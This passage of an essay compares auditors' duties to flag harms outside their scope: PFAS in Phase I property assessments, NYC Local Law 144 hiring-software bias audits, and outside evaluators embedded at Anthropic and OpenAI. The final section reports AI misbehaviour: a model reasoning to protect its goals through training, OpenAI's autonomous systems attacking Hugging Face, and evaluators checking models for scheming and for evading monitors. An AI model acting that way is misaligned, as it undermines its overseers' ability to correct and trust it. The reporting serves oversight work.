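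The standard for Phase I environmental site assessments listed PFAS among the "non-scope considerations", which a buyer may want to examine but a Phase I does not normally include. Asbestos and mould were already on the list. A footnote to the scope section applied the same label to "emerging contaminants that are not hazardous substances under CERCLA". According to the footnote, state law may already regulate these contaminants and federal law may do so later.

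The footnote also lets the client add such substances to the consultant's work. Under the scope section, the client and consultant should agree on any extra investigation before the assessment begins, considering the kind of property and the reason for the assessment. For a former plating works, the client might ask the consultant to search the purchasing records for PFAS products, or might pay separately for water samples.

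ASTM did not have to follow CERCLA's list. CERCLA excludes petroleum from its hazardous substances, but ASTM includes it because buyers of commercial property customarily ask about it. ASTM could have made a similar exception for PFAS.

The main objection to covering PFAS in property assessments justifies a narrow clause, limited to sites such as plating works and places where people used firefighting foam, rather than leaving PFAS out. The objection is that PFAS are almost everywhere. A national survey in 2017 and 2018 found PFOA and PFOS in the blood of nearly all its participants. If an old carpet were enough for a finding, consultants would flag most buildings and buyers would learn nothing from the findings.

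The lawyers Brown, Langer and colleagues warned that a Phase I assessment could miss a significant environmental concern, because it did not have to address a PFAS compound until the EPA listed that compound under CERCLA. A buyer could therefore receive a report that met the standard but omitted the most expensive problem on the site.

### The designation of PFOA and PFOS

The EPA proposed designating PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under CERCLA on 6 September 2022, and the final rule took effect in July 2024. Until then they had been only "pollutants or contaminants", which limited the EPA's powers and often left the public to pay for clean-ups, according to Crowell & Moring's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Designation of PFOA and PFOS as CERCLA Hazardous Substances*. The EPA can now recover its costs under strict, joint and several liability, so one responsible party may have to pay the whole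 bill even if it wasn't careless. Property owners who pay for a clean-up can also sue responsible parties, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing.

EPA's *Questions and Answers about Designation of PFOA and PFOS as Hazardous Substances* explains that the rule does not automatically make anyone liable or require anyone to investigate or clean up a site. The EPA also does not intend to pursue certain parties where it would be unfair, and its examples include farmers, water utilities and local fire departments but not metal platers.

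ASTM's standard follows CERCLA's definition of a hazardous substance, so PFOA and PFOS came within its scope when the rule took effect, without any change to the standard's wording. EPA's *FAQs*, last updated in December 2025, confirm that inquiries under the agency's brownfields programme, which supports the reuse of polluted land, must now consider signs of PFOA and PFOS releases.

The 2021 edition of the ASTM standard was still the most recent in June 2026. ASTM has published separate documents on PFAS, including a guide in 2023 and a sampling standard announced in ASTM (2026). A Phase I still excludes PFAS that are not hazardous substances under CERCLA unless the client adds them.

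Industry groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce challenged the designation in June 2024. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. EPA*, they argued that the EPA had stretched the phrase "may present substantial danger" to cover mere possibilities of harm. The court paused the case in February 2025 so that the EPA's new leaders could review the rule, and in September they decided to keep it.

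The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge on 18 August 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. EPA* (2026). The decision was unanimous, and President Trump had appointed two of the three judges, as Borst (2026) noted in *DC Circuit upholds EPA ‘forever chemicals’ Superfund rule*. The law firm Williams Mullen wrote that the designation would stand unless the full court or the Supreme Court reversed the decision. Another law firm, Holland & Knight, wrote that the EPA also plans a rule on how it will designate substances in future. That rule could affect how soon other PFAS enter the scope of a Phase I.

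### A former plating works in October 2022

In an invented example, a warehouse company wants to buy a former chrome-plating works for $2 million in October 2022, a month after the EPA's proposal. Many chrome platers added PFOS to their tanks to suppress toxic fumes. The consultant finds an empty drum of a PFOS fume suppressant beside a cracked floor drain, and some nearby houses have wells. The contract requires only an E1527-21 assessment.

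The drain is enough for the consultant to report likely chromium pollution as a recognized environmental condition. The consultant can treat the PFOS in three ways.

| Choice | Buyer | Seller | Consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Pays the full price without knowing the risk | Gets the full price, but may face a lawsuit later | Can cite the standard, but must explain the omission if sued |
| Separate note | Can test, bargain or withdraw | May have to delay the sale or accept less | Has written proof of the warning |
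| Full finding | Gets the warning, but under the wrong legal label | Can fairly dispute the finding | Has misapplied the 2022 definition |

Suppose there is a 40% chance that PFOS has polluted the groundwater, and cleaning it up would cost $3 million. The expected clean-up cost is $1.2 million, more than half the price of the property. A $20,000 test would remove most of the uncertainty. The buyer may not pay for the clean-up, but would still own a property that is hard to sell. After July 2024, the next buyer's consultant would have to report the same drum and drain as a likely release of a hazardous substance.

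Staying silent about the PFOS probably does little to help the buyer keep the innocent landowner defence, which depends on not knowing about pollution, because the chromium finding already puts that defence in doubt. The buyer probably needs to be a bona fide prospective purchaser, who can generally know about pollution but must take reasonable steps to prevent releases. That is difficult for someone who has never heard of the PFOS. The buyer would have a decent argument that the 2022 inquiry was adequate, because under ASTM's principles an assessment should be judged by what was reasonable at the time, but a court might not accept it.

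Leaving PFAS out of the assessment may help the seller get the full price, but if the seller ran the plating works, the buyer may be able to sue for clean-up costs after the designation. A note lets the buyer and seller test the water before the sale and agree on who pays for any clean-up. If the test finds nothing, which is more likely in this example, the seller has lost a few weeks but can show the result to other buyers.

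The consultant's legal position depends heavily on what the consultant noticed. An unhappy buyer can sue under the contract and would not face the obstacle that defeated the plaintiffs in Ultramares and Caparo, though the engagement terms may limit the damages. The consultant would point to the exclusion of emerging contaminants and to ASTM's principle against judging with hindsight. The buyer would reply that the standard "is not intended to represent or replace the standard of care". A consultant who never saw the drum has a strong defence, but it would be much harder to explain the lack of a warning if the consultant had photographed the drum, knew what it had contained and left it out of the report.

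In the note, the consultant could describe the drum and the drain, mention the EPA's proposal, and recommend testing before the purchase. The consultant should also state that PFAS are outside the agreed scope and were not investigated, so that the note is less likely to look like a promise to search for other dangers.

Reporting the PFOS as a recognized environmental condition would have been wrong in 2022, however dangerous it was, because PFOS was not yet a hazardous substance under CERCLA. That label might also have led a lender to think the buyer already faced Superfund liability. If the client had added PFAS to the scope of work beforehand, the consultant could have given a full opinion on them as a business risk, separate from the standard findings.

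None of these choices informs the people who drink from the wells. The buyer may read the note, withdraw and tell nobody. The consultant should at least ask the buyer for permission to send the note to the seller and the state environmental agency. If the buyer refuses, a consultant who is an engineer faces the problem that NSPE's Board considered in the apartment and bridge cases. The danger is uncertain and slow to develop, but a water test could show whether the wells are contaminated, and the people at risk have no other obvious way to learn that they need one.

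### What a list of exclusions does to the auditor's duty

A standard that lists what it excludes is better than one with an unexplained gap, such as the invented swimming-pool checklist that has no clause on drains. A Phase I consultant knows that ASTM's committee considered emerging contaminants and left them to the client. The client can also find this out and ask for them to be included before the work starts.

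Optional PFAS work helps only if the client knows enough to ask for it. At 250,000 deals a year, roughly 670,000 took place between the publication of the 2021 edition and the designation. If one site in a hundred had a probable source of PFAS, about 6,700 buyers needed to ask for the extra work. A large developer's lawyers would probably have raised it, but a family buying its first workshop might not have known what PFAS were.

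Buyers are also more likely to read the report than the standard, a 59-page document that ASTM sells for $113. The report therefore needs to list the exclusions near its conclusions. Even then, readers may assume that the consultant checked everything not listed, although ASTM warns that the list is incomplete.

The more serious drawback is that a consultant can treat "non-scope" as permission to say nothing. ASTM expects the parties to settle the scope before the assessment begins, but the consultant doesn't find the drum until the site visit. By then the fee is fixed, the closing date may be near, and the consultant can cite the standard as a reason to leave the drum out of the report.

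ASTM could fix this by adding that consultants must mention an excluded danger they notice, even though they need not search for it. The standard already takes a consultant's actual knowledge into account in one situation, since it bars consultants from reusing information from an earlier assessment that they know is inaccurate. The new duty would need a threshold, or cautious consultants would attach a page of warnings to every report. A sensible threshold would be specific evidence of a release at the property, such as a PFOS drum beside a cracked drain, which an old carpet would not meet.

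## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

ASTM's property standard lists subjects that an assessment leaves out. New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, instead specifies a few calculations that every audit must include and lets the auditor add others. The required calculations compare men with women and racial groups with one another, so they would not reveal that a program rejects almost everyone over 50.

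The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. These audits are far simpler than audits of the most capable AI models.

### Tools, auditors and publication

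New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to give job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, a score, classification or recommendation. The software must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three cases: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Two employers can use the same program while only one needs an audit, because the other gives more weight to interviews.

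An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped use, develop or distribute the tool, and must not work for the employer or the software's vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer can choose and pay the auditor. The city does not approve auditors, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions.

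The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

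### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number selected by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

In an example from the city's rule, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor also calculates impact ratios by sex and for each combination of sex and race.

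US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's rule gives a second example, a tool that scores "culture fit", in which the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer that publishes that figure has complied with Local Law 144 and can keep using the tool, though doing so may break other laws against discrimination.

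For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This can miss discrimination among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, meaning both groups score above the median at the same rate. But if the employer interviews only the top 50 applicants, and 45 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is one-ninth of a man's.

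### What the calculation leaves out

- **Other protected groups.** The auditor does not have to examine age, disability, religion or pregnancy.
- **Whether the tool works.** Software that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1.00 for every large group. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English.
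- **Small groups.** The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's numbers and selection rate, so a patient reader can work out the ratio.
- **People of unknown sex or race.** The summary states how many there are, but the ratios exclude them.
- **The alternative.** Recruiters may be more biased than the software, but nobody has to audit them.

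### An invented tool that rejects older applicants

A hotel chain uses software to score video interviews and choose who advances to the next round. The chain sends the auditor a file on 1,000 applicants, which happens to include their years of birth.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Women | 500 | 240 | 48% | 0.96 | Yes |
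| Under 50 | 800 | 480 | 60% | 1.00 | No |
| 50 and over | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0.08 | No |

The ratios for race, and for race and sex combined, are all above 0.9. The auditor reports them and the chain posts the summary, so everyone has complied with Local Law 144. But the software selects younger applicants at 12 times the rate of older ones.

The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as older people applying for senior jobs with few openings, but it is large enough that the auditor should ask about it. Federal law prohibits age discrimination against workers aged 40 and over, so the tool may well be illegal. As with the bad wiring in NSPE's apartment case, other rules cover the harm, but the auditor did not come to check those rules.

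According to Consumer Reports, a tutoring company settled a federal lawsuit in 2023 over claims that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An age limit that a programmer typed in might not fall under Local Law 144, which covers only software in which the computer at least partly determines what to look for or how much weight to give it.

The hotel chain's auditor could add the two age rows in a few minutes. Without them, the published summary may mislead people, because many will take "bias audit" to cover every kind of bias. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that one software vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". An auditor who had seen the hotel chain's age figures and let the chain make that claim would be in an awkward position, rather like Continental's accountants.

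### What employers published

In October and November 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. After checking what the students found and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 employers with audits and 13 with notices.

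The employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use the kind of software the law covers, might give its scores too little weight for the law to apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

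Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these audits were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Both findings can be true because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. The first study's reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one low ratio.

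The larger study also raises doubts about the required figures. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. For audits that disclosed how many, the researchers calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the extreme case where all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. If those applicants resembled the others, the share was 28%.

Some auditors had too few real applicants, so they used test data, which the law allows. At least one used a random-number function to make up applicants' scores. An audit like that can comply because the city sets no requirements for the quality of test data, but it provides no evidence about how the software treats applicants.

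### What auditors said about doing more

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Several offered services beyond the required figures, including advice on reducing bias, better data management, staff training and help with other laws. Two said this work paid better than the audit.

Clients have agreed to buy most of these extras, whereas the hotel chain has not asked about age. But because each problem may lead to more paid work, auditors have some financial reason to mention problems privately, though none to tell the public.

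Some participants saw no conflict between being independent and giving advice, while others thought an auditor should assess the system and leave somebody else to fix it. Either view allows flagging, because the auditor doesn't have to recommend a remedy to tell the hotel chain that its software rejects 95% of older applicants. The same is true under the ISO rules for certifiers.

A client may not welcome the observation. One auditor likened clients' reactions to bad results to the stages of grief, starting with a claim that they must have sent the wrong data. Another described clients who had not collected data on sex or ethnicity and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. A more calculating client could delete the birth years before sending the file so that the auditor could not notice any age bias.

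The same interviews produced evidence that employers hide bad results. Wright and colleagues report that several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. These accounts come from a small group of people, but they fit the case of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas.

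An employer can save money by hiding an audit, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than a fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Local Law 144 does not stop a rejected applicant from using the published figures in court. The hotel chain's lawyers would have the same worry about an age calculation that the law does not require, and might tell the auditor not to write it down. A safe harbour for employers that investigate and fix a problem would give them less reason to hide what they find, though it could also protect employers that had discriminated for years.

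### Enforcement up to late 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one.

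New York State's audit of how the city enforces Local Law 144 covered July 2023 to June 2025, and the city agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

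The law was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) discussed it in a briefing for employers. The department has since become a greater enforcement risk for companies in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, describes the department as having more money, more staff and a more aggressive approach under its commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission.

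Stricter enforcement should lead more employers to publish audits, but it would not add age to the required calculations. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) separately requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, and that study could look beyond sex and race.

### Can the auditor report the age gap?

Local Law 144 neither requires nor forbids an auditor to report a harm that the law does not cover. It imposes duties on employers, so an auditor does not even have to tell the city that a client is illegally withholding an audit.

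| What the hotel chain's auditor could do | Position under Local Law 144 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the age ratio | Allowed, because the required calculations are a minimum | The client may withhold birth years |
| Tell the hotel chain | Allowed | It may choose another auditor next year |
| Publish the age ratio | Not required or forbidden | The chain controls its website, and the contract may restrict the auditor |
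| Tell the city | Not required or forbidden | The contract may require confidentiality, and the law has no safe harbour for auditors |

The city directs discrimination claims to its Commission on Human Rights. The department told auditors this in a briefing, *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), but did not tell them what to do if they found discrimination themselves.

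Professional ethics may not help much either. Groves and colleagues interviewed people from fields such as social statistics, software engineering and occupational psychology, and no recognised professional standard covers them all as bias auditors. One public commenter on the draft rules asked the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to set clear professional standards for auditors. The final rule defines independence but does not address an auditor's duties to applicants.

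The hotel chain's auditor should at least report the age figures in writing to the chain, which can stop using the software the same day. If the chain keeps using it, the case for going to the Commission is strong, because a rejected applicant of 58 knows only about their own rejection and cannot see the pattern. But the auditor would need legal advice about the contract first.

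## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

People who evaluate the most capable AI models mostly start from an agreement with the developer, whereas New York's bias auditors start from calculations that the city prescribes. The agreement settles what the evaluators will study, which records they can open and what they may publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agreed to let some of these evaluators work inside their offices and systems.

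Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI read internal records and meet staff, so they are more likely than evaluators without that access to come across a danger nobody asked them to look for. But nearly everything they see is confidential, so their agreement with the company largely determines whom they can tell.

Both companies' chief executives had promised this in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every leading developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of employees. In the passage quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the team's role is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to NPR's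 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team has six members, and Anthropic gave them company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

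According to Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information first. Anthropic says that some of what evaluators see could help malicious people and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of how the company trains its models.

Older arrangements gave developers more control over the text. On 1 September METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests of ability), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

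A developer with the right to edit a report can soften a warning without readers noticing, because they see only the final wording. A redaction leaves a gap, which the evaluator can point out if the agreement allows it. For the large assessment it published in November, METR negotiated permission to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

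### The November assessment

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next one, a developer may have less time to notice that a new model is dangerous, and outsiders may have even less time.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse data. The work was well under way before Anthropic announced the employee-like access, so it does not fully test that arrangement.

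*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys and data on model performance, computing power and staffing. They did not request or receive access to try unreleased models themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

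Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and a model may get much better at problems with checkable answers without improving as much at choosing which problem to work on. AP (2026) left out this limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

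The main measurement came from an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

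METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, about 8 of the extra 10 points would come from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but it called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

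### Most of the best evidence removed

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

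Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

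Anthropic's reason has merit, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing a recipe for it could make the danger worse. But the recipe is also worth a lot of money, so Anthropic would want to keep it secret even if it were harmless. A reader can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

METR's readers received a conclusion without the evidence behind it, as Brazil's mining regulator did with the Brumadinho dam. They are better off than the regulator was, because METR told them that evidence was missing and how uncertain the main estimate was. But they still cannot judge whether another team would have drawn the same conclusion from the same documents.

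METR's access helped the public in a way that no outside test could have. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report stating that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version, as Brinsa describes, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

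METR objected that Anthropic's public sentence could be defensible word by word and still leave readers with the wrong impression. The same kind of objection succeeded against Continental's accountants, though the stakes here were much lower. Nobody has shown that the sentence was false, and Anthropic did let the evaluators read the document that exposed the difference.

On the same day, METR published a separate judgement, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the "early warning threshold" for automated research, a statement that a developer with a veto might have been tempted to block.

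### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November: METR; Apollo Research, a safety lab that studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the work.

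| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit on scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Four specific claims about training, testing, internal use and detection |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | One training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning |
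| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Selected tests and a handful of models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, as a way to monitor, debug and align training runs | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for results the developer wants, so it may learn to get the reward in unintended ways. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and repeat its searches as it learns more. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

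Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months and plan to publish two reports. In the first stage, their access will include selected released and unreleased models, training data, records of behaviour that monitors flagged, and researchers who can explain them.

Transluce's pilot assessment at OpenAI runs for six weeks from early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can read raw "chains of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.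 Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have yet to settle the details.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. But he judged that the pilots did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. The pilots may well meet the looser commitment in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September.

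### What employees can tell the evaluators

Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can publish that fact and explain how it limits the conclusions.

A reasonable argument for this rule is that an engineer chatting in a corridor may exaggerate, misremember or know only half the story, and a published report could present the remark as a fact about the company. Under the rule, OpenAI has to confirm the point, leave Apollo to prove it from records, or let readers know that it would not confirm it.

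The rule on who may talk to evaluators is harder to defend. OpenAI pre-approves certain employees for conversations with Apollo. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots".

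This matters a great deal for dangers outside the evaluation's scope. The engineer in NSPE's apartment case learned about the bad wiring only because the owner mentioned it. An OpenAI employee worried about something Apollo did not come to study would have to raise it knowing that the company will hear about the conversation. Some would do so anyway, but employees who fear for their jobs, and who may know the most, are less likely to.

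OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides can be right, because a researcher can have deep access to one training run but no access to the messages in which staff discuss what went wrong with another.

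### What may reach the public

OpenAI sees the evaluators' reports before publication and can request redactions. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It can also say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

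Transluce also accepted a much stricter limit than a redaction right. It cannot publish any results about "internal-only" models, which OpenAI uses itself but has not released. At least one of the models its staff will examine is internal-only. If Transluce finds that the released models behave well but the internal one lies to its testers, it can publish only the first finding.

Such a finding can be important even if nobody was looking for it. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals. Because Apollo published this, other developers can now look for the behaviour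 in their own models. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator who saw it in one of OpenAI's internal-only models could not publish the finding.

Transluce will, however, give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Committee. If that does not settle the matter, Transluce can raise concerns with the Committee directly. Reporting to the Committee helps only if someone on it reads past the summary, which Jensen Farms' distributor apparently did not do.

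The evaluators may also have to wait before publishing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in September included time to fix problems before findings are published. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on "responsible disclosure periods". A short wait makes sense when publication would show attackers a weakness that OpenAI can repair within two weeks. It is harder to justify if the danger comes from something OpenAI is already doing and intends to continue.

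### Claims that METR left out

An evaluator with full editorial control still has to decide what to include. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, METR was unusually frank about how it made some of those decisions.

The companies could not veto the report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which METR had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But it had also agreed to several terms that protected them:

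- Until it approved the use of its non-public information, any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason.
- A company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself.
- METR told readers about a redaction only if METR considered it highly relevant to the conclusions about risk.

Some interesting details that supported the report's main claims were therefore left out without a note. METR described its judgement about which redactions to mention as subjective, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

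The silent exit is the most troubling of these terms. If METR had found something alarming at a company, the company could have left the pilot, and METR had agreed in advance not to draw attention to the departure. The public might never have heard about the finding or the exit. By contrast, Section 10A requires an American auditor who resigns over serious, uncorrected law-breaking to report it to the SEC.

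METR offered the option because its work relies on strong relationships with the companies. It also acknowledged sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were not "solidly defensible" and mattered little to the core assessment. It tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies.

On its own, leaving out such claims is ordinary editing, since any careful author drops a remark that is both shaky and beside the point, even one that flatters the company. But METR listed these omissions among the effects of its need to get on with the companies, so a flattering claim of the same quality might not have received the same scrutiny.

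METR's test also works badly for uncovered harms. An evaluator who notices a danger in passing has usually not investigated it, so the claim is not yet solidly defensible. The danger lies outside the agreed questions, so the claim is not relevant to the core assessment. A warning about a serious danger would therefore fail both halves of the test, for the same reasons gossip would. The engineer who suspected a defect in the bridge wall was in this position, and the report did not include his observation.

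An evaluator could avoid this by also asking how bad the harm would be if the suspicion were right. It can leave out a doubtful claim that a company's staff are disorganised, but if the doubtful claim is that a model has helped someone design a weapon, the evaluator should at least tell the company in writing and say how weak the evidence is. METR could include such warnings in the private report it also prepared for each company.

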